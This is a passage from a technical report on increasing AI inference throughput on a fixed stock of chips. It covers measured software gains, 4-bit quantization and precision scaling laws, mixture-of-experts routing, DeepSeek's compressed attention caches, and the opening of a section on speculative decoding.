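NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark* shows the combined effect of such methods on 24 GB200 chips replaying an hour of coding-agent traffic. The plain setup processed about 1,700 tokens a second per chip. Speculative decoding raised this to about 4,000, and sending each request to the chips that already held its cache raised it to about 4,400. Separating the stages and moving spare caches to ordinary memory raised it to about 5,400. These figures are approximate readings from the vendor's own plot.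 Part of the gain comes from larger batches, because the number of simultaneous sessions rose from 8 to 32 over these steps.

### Measured gains on unchanged chips

The cleanest evidence of how much software can improve inference comes from tests of the same model on the same chips at different dates. InferenceX has many of these. Patel and colleagues cover DeepSeek R1. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) and PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang* follow DeepSeek V4 Pro from its release in late April 2026. For Kimi, SemiAnalysis' March figures can be compared with its summer ones. Except for the MI355X, the gains below compare total throughput at about the same speed per user.

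| Chip | Model | Period | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | DeepSeek R1 | Four months from October 2025 | None | Patel and colleagues |
| B200 | DeepSeek R1 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Up to 2× | Patel and colleagues |
| B200 | Kimi K2.5 and successors | March to summer 2026 | 1.6× to 2× | SemiAnalysis |
| B200 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Late April to early June 2026 | 1.7× | Shan and colleagues |
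| GB300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April to June 2026 | 2.1× to 2.6× | PyTorch |
| MI355X (AMD) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | First 26 days | Over 100× | Shan and colleagues |

The gain was a hundredfold mostly because performance was so poor at first. On release day, AMD's chip could give each user only one or two tokens a second, and it had to run the model with 8-bit numbers because the 4-bit version did not work. The engineers then replaced slow general-purpose code with kernels written for the chip.

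PyTorch's headline figure for the GB300 is a fivefold gain, from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens a second per chip, but it compares an April system without speculative decoding to a June system with it. The table gives the like-for-like figures. Those gains came from many separate changes, such as merging kernels so that intermediate results make fewer trips to memory, and tracking cache space more accurately so that more requests fit in a batch. One change reduced some of the model's intermediate numbers from 8 bits to 4, which is quantization rather than better scheduling. The Kimi figures may also include the effect of speculative decoding, since the March runs didn't use it and the later ones may have.

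Vendors report gains of similar size or larger. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* cites Nvidia's claim that six months of software work produced up to 2.7 times more throughput for DeepSeek R1 on GB300 racks in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Nvidia also says that software cut the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, a smaller open model from OpenAI, from $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens in two months. Companies choose which results to publicize, so these gains are probably near the top of the range.

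A faster system adds AI workers only if its output is still correct. In the weeks after DeepSeek V4's release, Nvidia's serving program stopped with an error because one kernel did not support the model's dimensions. The company's engineers removed the check that raised the error instead of fixing the kernel. Shan and colleagues report that the program then ran at its default settings for over a week without crashing, but produced invalid text. InferenceX now checks accuracy alongside speed, but as of February 2026 it did so only with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that are very easy for current models. Such a test would catch a broken system but could easily miss a small loss of quality.

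The unchanged H200 may be the most informative row in the table for a fixed chip stock. Patel and colleagues explain that its software was good from the start and already close to the chip's theoretical peak for that task. The chips that gained most were new or were running a newly released model. If hardware stopped changing, engineers would have years to tune their software to it, and most chips would end up in the H200's position. New model designs would reopen the gap between actual throughput and the hardware's limit, since they need new kernels and new ways to manage the cache. Closing that gap would bring throughput back towards the limit for the new model, so these doublings would not multiply from one model to the next.

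## Quantization, or using fewer bits per number

When software already runs close to the hardware's limit, chips can produce more tokens only if each token needs less data or less arithmetic. Quantization reduces the data by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, though this introduces rounding error. Developers long used 16 bits per number. At 4 bits, the same parameters take up a quarter of the space, so the chips can read them in a quarter of the time.

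### How rounding works

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, and a 4-bit number only 16. The common 4-bit floating-point format, FP4, can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. INT4, the main alternative, uses evenly spaced whole numbers.

A model's parameters rarely fit these values, so the software first divides them by a scale factor that turns the largest one into 6. It then rounds each result to the nearest available value and stores the 4-bit numbers along with the scale. Multiplying by the scale gives back an approximation of the originals. For eight numbers with a scale of 0.1, the steps are:

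| Original | 0.03 | −0.11 | 0.24 | −0.42 | 0.07 | 0.60 | −0.19 | 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.1 | 2.4 | −4.2 | 0.7 | 6 | −1.9 | 3.3 |
| Rounded to FP4 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | −4 | 0.5 | 6 | −2 | 3 |
| Multiplied by 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.30 |

No number is off by more than 0.04. But a single outlier can erase most of the information in the numbers around it. If the sixth number were 6.0 instead of 0.60, the scale would have to be 1, and five of the other seven numbers would round to zero.

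Engineers limit the damage by giving each small block of numbers its own scale. If B numbers of n bits share a scale of m bits, each takes n + m/B bits on average. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses blocks of 32 with an 8-bit scale, or 4.25 bits per number. Its scale must be a power of two, so in the example it would be 0.125 instead of 0.1, and the 0.60 would come back as 0.50. NVFP4, Nvidia's format, avoids most of this error with blocks of 16 and finer scales, at 4.5 bits per number. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report from Nvidia, describes a way to spread outliers across a block. The software multiplies each block by a matrix that mixes its numbers, and applies a matching matrix to the numbers the block will be multiplied by next, so the result stays the same.

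### What to round, and when

Running a model mostly means multiplying weights, the parameters in its layers, by activations, the intermediate results for each token. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. Weights don't change after training, so the software can round them carefully in advance. It has to round activations while the model runs, and they tend to contain worse outliers. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 268 training experiments on small models. When both weights and activations had 4 bits, the main source of error was outliers in one input within each layer. Keeping that input at 8 bits reduced the error from activations to about the level of the error from weights. Engineers can also quantize the KV cache, which matters most for long inputs.

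The method that takes the least compute is to round the weights of a finished model. GPTQ, a widely used program for this, runs sample text through the model and rounds the weights so that each layer's output changes as little as possible.

Quantization-aware training adapts a model to rounded weights before release. Each forward pass uses the rounded weights, but the training software also keeps a precise copy and applies its adjustments to that, because a typical adjustment is far too small to move a weight from one 4-bit value to the next. Over many steps, this produces weights that still work after rounding. Low-precision training also does the multiplications of training itself in 4 or 8 bits, which makes training faster as well.

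### When fewer bits make a chip faster

If a chip stores weights in 4 bits but multiplies in 16, it must expand them before each multiplication. It moves less data and does the same arithmetic. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, give a formula for the resulting gain:

speedup = max(1, P₁ν / 16m) / max(1, P₂ν / 16m)

P₁ and P₂ are the bits per weight before and after, m is the batch size, and ν is the number of operations the chip can do in the time it reads one byte. For Nvidia's L40S chip, the predicted speedup from going from 16 bits to 4.25 is 3.8-fold for batches up to 111. The gain then shrinks, and it disappears above 418 because arithmetic has become the limit on speed. In a test with a single input, the measured gain was 3.7-fold. At 1.25 bits it was 7.6-fold, well short of the predicted 12.8, and at a batch size of 256 the researchers measured no speedup.

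Compute-bound work speeds up only if the chip can multiply the short numbers directly, which requires short activations as well as short weights. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do this. The GB200 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast. The GB300 does 4-bit arithmetic six times as fast as 16-bit. The older H100 has circuits for 8-bit numbers but not for 4-bit floating-point numbers (FP4).

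Many 4-bit models cannot use the fast 4-bit circuits even on new chips. DeepSeek V4 combines 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations, and its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the same peak speed for this combination as for 8-bit numbers throughout. Kimi K2.5 uses 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations (W4A16), so its arithmetic runs at 16-bit speed. AMD engineers converted it to 8-bit activations to avoid this limit on AMD's MI325X chip. The 16-bit activations probably also help explain why Kimi's 4-bit integers gave only half the throughput of NVFP4 in SemiAnalysis' tests.

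Poor software can make a quantized model slower. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models, gives figures for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on one H100. At 16 bits, the model takes up 62 gigabytes and produces about 145 tokens a second. At 8 bits, it takes up 34 gigabytes and produces 155. At 4 bits, it takes up 18 gigabytes but produces only 31, because the serving program has no working kernels for that format and model.

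How much 4-bit numbers help a fixed stock of chips depends on the age of the chips. The GB200 and GB300 racks, about 40% of world capacity at the end of 2025, have circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. H100s lack them, so 4-bit weights mainly speed up decode with small batches and free memory for caches.

### Scaling laws for precision

Researchers measure the damage from rounding as a rise in loss, the penalty a model receives for giving a low probability to the actual next token. In 2024, two groups concluded that this damage would grow as developers trained models on more data.

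Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models and rounded their weights afterwards. The added loss followed

δ = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the bits per weight, and the other letters are fitted constants. Since a and b were similar, the damage depended roughly on tokens per parameter, and every bit removed multiplied it by the same factor. Past a certain point, more training data made the rounded model worse. The explanation Kumar and colleagues suggested is that a model trained on more data packs more information into its weights, so rounding destroys more of it. They also estimated that 7 to 8 bits was the best precision for training, and that going below 4 would require models more than four times as large.

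*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from over 1,500 rounded versions of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In its formula, the loss added by rounding grows with roughly the square root of the training data, so ten times the data more than triples it. Halving the bits multiplies it by about 45. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts serious damage (an added loss of 0.2) at 17 trillion training tokens with 4-bit weights, 1 trillion with 3-bit weights and 7 billion with 2-bit weights.

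Later work weakened the link between more training data and larger rounding error. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured rounding error throughout the training of six families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the error stayed nearly flat over about 10 trillion tokens, then jumped when the developers lowered the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), as developers usually do near the end of training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment by Kumar and colleagues. With the original learning-rate schedule, error rose with more data. When they held the learning rate steady and lowered it only at the end, error rose more slowly in a model with 70 million parameters and did not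 rise in one with 160 million.

One proposed reason is that lowering the learning rate leads the model into a region where small changes to the weights do more harm. Developers can't just skip lowering the rate, because doing so improves the unrounded model. They can reduce the damage from rounding by using a higher learning rate overall, or by averaging the weights from several points in training.

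With quantization-aware training, the amount of training data has even less effect on the loss that rounding adds. When Chen and colleagues increased the training data tenfold, the loss added by 4-bit weights rose by 43%, whereas the 2024 formula for rounding after training predicts that it would more than triple. The added loss was also smaller in larger models, and the formula they fitted predicts that it falls by more than a third if parameters and data both grow tenfold. In *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025), Dremov, Grangier and colleagues fitted a law to 757 runs at 1 to 6 bits and likewise found that larger models tolerate fewer bits. The best share of training to do with rounded weights grows with the amount of data per byte of model. At 1 bit, choosing that share well instead of using a fixed 10% can halve the computation needed to reach the same loss.

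All these formulas come from small models. The largest models in the fits by Kumar, Chen and Dremov and their colleagues had between 0.2 and 0.8 billion parameters, so applying the formulas to a trillion-parameter model means extrapolating more than a thousandfold. For 4 bits, large models now provide better evidence.

### Four bits in practice

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open model with 117 billion parameters, in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI stored the model's expert weights in MXFP4 and included the rounding in the last stage of training. Experts are the parts of a mixture-of-experts model that each process only some of the tokens, and in this model they hold over 90% of the parameters. The whole model fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

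Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, did the same with INT4 for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. The file is 594 gigabytes, down from about a terabyte for the earlier Kimi K2 Instruct, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports about twice the generation speed. NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* gives the doubling for low-latency mode, which fits the formula for small batches. Moonshot used quantization-aware training because rounding often hurts models that reason at length. Moonshot reports all of the model's scores at 4 bits, so they show that a 4-bit model can be strong but not how much the rounding hurt it. *INT4 vs FP4*, a community post, attributes the choice of INT4 to export controls, which have kept Chinese developers on older Nvidia chips without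 FP4 circuits.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, also has 4-bit expert weights. DeepSeek added the rounding to 4 bits after the main training run. The chips can expand these weights to 8 bits without further error, so DeepSeek could keep its existing 8-bit training software.

Nvidia has gone further and used 4-bit numbers for most of the training. It trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens this way and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit version's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly over 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit version scored 62.58 and the 8-bit version 62.62. The 4-bit version did slightly better in mathematics, 86.9 against 86.2, and worse in coding, 56.7 against 59.5. Nvidia ran both models at 16 bits for these tests,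 so the scores measure the effect of 4-bit training, not of 4-bit inference.

Some layers still need more bits. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, found that training an 8-billion-parameter model broke down after about 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4 bits. When the last 15% of layers used 16 bits, the model completed training on a trillion tokens, with a loss less than 1.2% above that of a fully 16-bit model. For a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the gap was under 0.81%. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) reports a final loss of 3.335 instead of 3.328 for a model with gpt-oss-20b's design. That model needed 5% more training steps to reach a set target.

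By 2026 Nvidia was using the method for its main open models. It trained the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an even larger run. Three times during that run, Nvidia branched off a copy and continued training it at 16 bits. The copies' losses differed from the main run's by less than 0.4% on average. Each copy started from weights trained at 4 bits and ran for only 74 billion tokens, so this test can't show how good a model trained at 16 bits from the start would have been. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists both 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Nvidia's October 2026 models.

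### A large model at few bits or a small one at many

A developer with a fixed amount of memory can fill it with a smaller number of precise weights or a larger number of rough ones. Maskey and colleagues tested this tradeoff with three models that each need about 7.8 gigabytes for their weights. They trained each model on 150 billion tokens and used quantization-aware training for the two low-bit models. The low-bit models used values fitted to the distribution of their weights rather than evenly spaced values.

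| | 4 billion parameters, 16 bits | 12 billion, 4 bits | 31 billion, 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 12.8 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 89 | 79 | 61 |
| Arithmetic per token | 1× | 3× | about 8× |

The 4-bit model is clearly better than the 16-bit one. The 1-bit model is only slightly better than the 4-bit model on most of the tests and worse on a few, and it needs 2.6 times as much arithmetic. The 1-bit model is therefore attractive for a laptop, where memory is scarce and there is one user, but a poor choice for a data center with large batches.

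The experiment also favors low precision. The 31-billion-parameter model was trained on fewer than five tokens per parameter, while Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, was trained on about 2,000. Both 2024 papers found that lightly trained models are the easiest to round.

Ternary models, whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, need about 1.58 bits per weight. The best-known ternary and 1-bit designs are the BitNet series. Chen and colleagues note that these models do better than models rounded after training but worse than full-precision models. For comparison, OpenAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek have large 4-bit models.

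### What is left below 4 bits

From 4 bits, two halvings remain before each weight is a single bit. Suppose Kimi K2.6 could go to 2 bits and then to 1 with no loss of quality, while the speed of arithmetic stayed the same. On the ideal 72-chip rack with 8,000 tokens of input per request, output would rise by these factors:

| Users in the batch | Decode alone, 2 bits | Decode alone, 1 bit | Prefill and decode together, 2 bits | Prefill and decode together, 1 bit |
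|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9× | 3.4× | 1.9× | 3.4× |
| 1,000 | 1.5× | 1.9× | 1.05× | 1.05× |
| 10,000 | 1.1× | 1.1× | 1× | 1× |

Shrinking the weights speeds up large batches only a little, because the chips spend most of their time on arithmetic or on reading caches. Smaller weights would hardly help in Epoch AI's estimate for a real rack, which requires nearly 12,000 requests at once. Long agent sessions gain somewhat more because fewer of them fit in a batch. With a hundred agents at 128,000 tokens each, the chips read 450 gigabytes of cache and 500 gigabytes of weights at every step, so 2-bit weights would make decode about 1.4 times as fast.

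Quality would also fall. In the scaling law that Maskey and colleagues fitted, a model with N parameters at P bits performs like a precise model with N × (1 − e^(−P/3.32)) parameters. That makes it possible to calculate how much larger a low-bit model must be to match a 4-bit one:

| Bits per weight, with scales | Effective share of parameters | Parameters needed to match 4 bits | Memory for those weights |
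|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 | 72% | 1× | 1× |
| 2.25 | 49% | 1.5× | 0.78× |
| 1.25 | 31% | 2.3× | 0.68× |

At equal quality, halving the precision to 2 bits saves about a fifth of the memory but increases arithmetic by nearly half. This would lower τ on a compute-bound rack. The formula comes from models with at most 3.9 billion parameters. Dremov and colleagues' results suggest that larger models would lose less, though a 1-bit weight also has less room to store facts.

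Using fewer bits for activations offers a larger gain. For a model with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, reducing the activations to 4 bits would let a GB200 do its main multiplications twice as fast. In the 8,000-token example, this would raise the rack's compute-bound limit by a factor of about 1.6 rather than 2, because the attention arithmetic would not speed up. The gain depends on controlling outliers in the activations, and H100s could not get it because they have no FP4 circuits.

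## Mixture-of-experts and compressed context memory

Where quantization no longer helps, developers can still reduce arithmetic and cache reading by changing the model's design. A mixture-of-experts model does less arithmetic per token, and newer forms of attention need a much smaller KV cache. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses both and has published detailed reports on its models.

### How routing works

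Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention relates a token to earlier ones, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router. The router scores every expert for the token and sends it to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up those experts' outputs, weighted by score. The model chooses experts again for each token at each layer.

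DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts in each of its 61 layers. Each token uses six of them, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, of which 49 billion, or about 3%, are active, meaning that a given token uses them.

A model's active parameters determine most of the arithmetic it does per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares the computation needed to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, with that needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. Training took about 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama. Running either model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so the roughly tenfold gap remains at inference.

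The memory a model needs depends on its total parameters, because any token may need any expert. At 8 bits each, V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes and Llama's 405. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two models trained on the same trillion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters did slightly better than a dense model with 6.1 billion. It needed less than a seventh of the computation but nearly three times as much memory.

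### Why batch size matters

For a single user, the chips read only the experts that the current token needs, so they save data movement as well as arithmetic. In a batch, different tokens need different experts. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) gives the expected number of experts that the chips must read in each layer:

experts read = E × (1 − (1 − k/E)^B)

E is the number of experts, k the number each token uses, and B the number of tokens in the batch. The formula assumes that tokens choose independently and evenly. For V4-Pro it gives:

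| Tokens in the batch | Experts read, out of 384 | Tokens per expert read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 56 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 304 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 384 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 384 | 156 |

With a batch of 100 tokens, the chips read four fifths of the experts but use each for only two tokens, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle. Like Kimi K2.6, V4-Pro needs a batch of nearly 10,000 tokens to keep a GB200's arithmetic units busy. Each expert then processes about 156 tokens, which is enough to keep the units busy at their 8-bit speed, and a dense model would need a total batch of only 156 tokens to do the same.

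*Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) reports that when a Qwen3 model processed 821 tokens together, most experts received fewer than 200. Nvidia's A100 chip needs roughly 256 to 512 tokens per expert to run efficiently. This shortfall has grown as models have become sparser, with each token using a smaller share of the parameters. According to *Sieve* (2026), a batch of 64 makes almost all expert computations compute-bound in Mixtral, an early mixture-of-experts model, but leaves 89% bandwidth-bound in the newer Qwen3-Next.

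### Spreading experts over many chips

Large operators get bigger batches by having many chips share one copy of the model. Suppose each chip serves 32 users of DeepSeek-V3, which has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. With eight chips, the batch has 256 tokens and each expert processes eight of them on average. With 144 chips, the batch has 4,608 tokens and each expert processes 144 on average.

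DeepSeek used 144 chips per copy of the model for decode, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Each chip held two routed experts and the shared expert for every layer. This gave 288 places for 256 routed experts, and DeepSeek filled the other 32 with duplicates. Each H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, produced about 1,850 tokens a second. For prefill, where long inputs already supply many tokens, DeepSeek used only 32 chips per copy.

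When the experts are spread across chips, each token must travel over the network to its experts and back at every layer. Zhao and colleagues calculate that this would limit V3 to 67 tokens a second per user on an ordinary data-center network, but to about 1,200 on the much faster links inside a GB200 rack. Software can hide part of the delay by computing with one group of experts while sending tokens to the next. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with conventional software.

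Chips holding popular experts can also delay the others. *ISER-MoE* (2026) reports that copying busy experts to other chips while V4-Pro was running on a GB300 rack raised output by only 1.4% to 1.9%, so uneven loads were probably not wasting much of that rack's time.

### How sparse a model can be

If only the amount of arithmetic matters, researchers have not found a point at which making a model sparser stops helping. Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models and found that sparse models' advantage over dense ones grows steadily as the share of active parameters falls, and also grows with the size of the training run. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) found in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* that predicted loss kept falling up to the sparsest designs in their range, which leave 98.5% of parameters inactive for each token.

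The result changed when Sarkar and colleagues fixed the hardware and training time instead of the number of operations. On four servers of B200 chips running for five days, a less sparse model had a lower predicted loss because the sparsest models used the chips too inefficiently. This analysis covers only training. At inference, the main drawback of sparsity is the extra memory it requires.

*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) gives higher optimal active shares than these results because it minimizes loss at a fixed total size, without counting the extra arithmetic that more active parameters require. Its optimum is 40% for a model with 30 billion parameters and 22% for one with 671 billion. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, activates 5.5%. It therefore does a quarter of the arithmetic that a 22% share would require, at a somewhat higher loss.

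The share of parameters active for each token in DeepSeek's largest models fell from 9% in V2 to 5.5% in V3 and 3% in V4-Pro, and it is also about 3% in Kimi K2.6. Halving the share again without reducing the number of active parameters would double the memory the model needs. A shortage of training text could also limit further reductions, because mixture-of-experts models overfit more than dense ones when trained on repeated data, according to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026).

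### Long contexts and the case for dense models

Long contexts limit the batch size. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), in *The qs Inequality*, argue that a dense model of equal quality can then be faster. Suppose each token uses a share s of the experts, and the dense model needs r times as many parameters as the mixture-of-experts model activates. If both run the same batch and it uses every expert, the amounts of feed-forward weights they read per token have the ratio

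mixture-of-experts / dense = 1 / (r × s)

DeepSpeed-MoE, an early model, used one of 128 experts for each token. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena estimate r at 4 to 5, so the model would read 26 to 32 times as much as its dense equivalent. For DeepSeek-V3 with 128,000-token contexts, they predict that a dense equivalent would have 4.5 times the throughput.

This prediction comes from a model of the hardware rather than a test, and it applies only when decode is bandwidth-bound. In prefill, or with very large batches, the mixture-of-experts model is faster because it does less arithmetic. Its disadvantage in decode also shrinks if each user's cache is smaller, because more users then fit in memory and each expert processes more tokens each time its weights are read.

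### Four ways to shrink the work of attention

In ordinary attention, each layer has many heads, and each head computes its own key and value for every token. DeepSeek-V3 instead uses compressed latent attention, which stores one shorter list of numbers per token in each layer and uses learned matrices to produce all the heads' keys and values from it. The list has 576 numbers, so at 16 bits each, the model's 61 layers need 70 kilobytes per token. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes per token, even though its heads already share keys and values in groups.

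DeepSeek-V3.2 uses sparse attention. Its indexer, a small calculation that takes little compute, scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current one. The model then attends only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1.6% of a 128,000-token context. This reduces arithmetic and data movement, but the model must still store the entries for all earlier tokens because a later token may need any of them. The indexer also has to score the whole context at every layer, and *IndexCache* (2026) notes that this becomes a significant share of attention's compute in very long contexts.

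DeepSeek-V4 uses learned weights to combine the cache entries of neighboring tokens into one. Its layers alternate between two kinds. The first merges every four tokens, which turns a million tokens into 250,000 entries, and applies sparse attention to them. The second merges every 128 tokens, which leaves about 7,800 entries, and attends to all of them. Every layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens unmerged to preserve nearby detail. At a million tokens of context, V4-Pro uses 27% of DeepSeek-V3.2's arithmetic per token and 10% of its cache, although V4-Pro has more active parameters. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, uses 10% of V3.2's arithmetic and 7% of its cache.

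**Sharing across layers.** DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, has 40 layers, but only four of them produce a long-range cache. Five layers reuse each of the first three caches, and 19 reuse the fourth. The remaining two layers see only the latest 128 tokens. The first three caches merge every two tokens, while the fourth keeps every token separate. One entry takes up 356 bytes, made up of 512 numbers for attention and 128 for the indexer, at 4 bits each plus scales. The cache per token is therefore

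3 × 356/2 + 356 = 890 bytes

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that this is 437 times less than the company's first model used, which implies about 389 kilobytes for that model. It is 79 times less than V3 used. Since V3, storing fewer entries has cut the memory by a factor of 24, and storing each entry in fewer bytes has cut it by a further factor of 3.2.

The same design nearly halves the work of prefill. The fourth cache, which serves the upper 20 layers, comes directly from the output of the lower 20, so the chips can skip the upper layers for all but the last 128 input tokens. As a result, the 552-billion-parameter model activates 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode. It has another 196 billion parameters in lookup tables that the server can keep in ordinary memory.

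Limiting the upper layers to the last 128 tokens is an approximation, because an exact calculation would need more of the input. LMSYS (2026), which develops the serving program SGLang, tested it with 8,000-token inputs. Prefill throughput rose 1.56-fold on eight H200 chips and 1.37-fold on four GB300s. The model was correct on 453 of 480 attempts at competition mathematics both with and without the approximation.

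### How many contexts fit

The table shows how many contexts of 128,000 tokens fit in one terabyte of memory used only for caches. The V4-Pro figure is an estimate from DeepSeek's percentages. The table leaves out the separate store for the latest 128 tokens, which in V4.1-Flash adds about 3 megabytes per context.

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens | Contexts per terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
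| First DeepSeek model | 389 KB | 50 GB | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 9 GB | 111 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 5 KB | about 0.65 GB | about 1,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.11 GB | about 8,800 |

Older chips benefit too. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which is too little to hold V3's parameters at 8 bits. V4.1-Flash, with 4-bit expert weights, takes up about 300 gigabytes, leaving room for roughly 3,000 long contexts.

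Fitting 79 times as many contexts in memory increases the number of AI workers by less than 79 times, because arithmetic soon becomes the limit. At 30% of peak speed, those eight H100s could do the arithmetic for about 150,000 output tokens a second, or 50 for each of 3,000 users. If the cache shrank by another factor of four, the server could hold contexts for 12,000 users, but the total output would stay the same and each user would get only about 12 tokens a second.

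Smaller caches also take up less disk space while an agent waits for a tool or a person. V4.1-Flash needs an eighth as much as V4-Flash, and DeepSeek keeps the long-range caches for at least 72 hours.

In its release note, DeepSeek (2026) announced that from September 14 it would send all requests for its larger model, V4-Pro, to the new V4.1-Flash, citing better performance, cost and speed. It also acknowledged that V4.1-Flash trails the largest models on scientific agent tasks that need expert knowledge.

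### Which gains need a new model

Operators can, without retraining the model, spread experts over more chips, duplicate heavily used experts and overlap communication with arithmetic. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes serving V4-Pro on H20 chips, which are still widely used although they lack circuits for 4-bit arithmetic.

Developers can make some changes to the model itself by training an existing model further. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains how DeepSeek added sparse attention this way. DeepSeek first trained the indexer alone on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the full attention, then trained the whole model on 944 billion. The converted model performed about as well as the original on standard tests and scored four points higher on one independent test of long contexts. DeepSeek also introduced V4.1-Flash's 4-bit cache after the main training run.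 Developers can also convert a trained dense model into a mixture-of-experts model. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) mentions this method, called upcycling, in its survey of earlier work.

The largest cache reductions came in models that DeepSeek trained from scratch, V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. By that estimate, H100s running at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed would need about 4,000 chip-days for the V3.2 conversion, 83,000 for V4.1-Flash and 190,000 for V4-Pro. These figures exclude attention, later training stages and all earlier experiments.

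Even so, the training would take only a small share of the computing power of a company with a large stock of chips. If a company used a million H100s for inference and a model like V4.1-Flash doubled their throughput, the extra output would match that of a million more chips. It would make up for the 83,000 chip-days of the final training run in about two hours. If experiments and failed runs used a hundred times as many chip-days as the final run, making up for them would take a little over eight days. Larger models would need more computing power to train, but a fixed stock of chips would still leave plenty for redesigns like these. A complete halt to training would rule out even the V3.2 conversion and leave only the changes to serving software.

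## Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of each forward pass without changing the main model's weights, whereas quantization and sparser models reduce the work of each pass. A fast drafter guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all together. If the chip is limited by memory bandwidth, the check takes little extra time, because the chip reads the same parameters whether it processes one token per user or five.

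Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, independently developed speculative decoding.

### The algorithm

Each round has these steps:

1. The drafter produces g tokens. For each position, d(x) is the probability it gives to token x.
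2. The main model processes all g tokens in one pass, which gives its own probability p(x) at each position and at the position after the last draft.
3. Going from left to right, the system accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, p(x)/d(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything after it. It then draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − d(x)).
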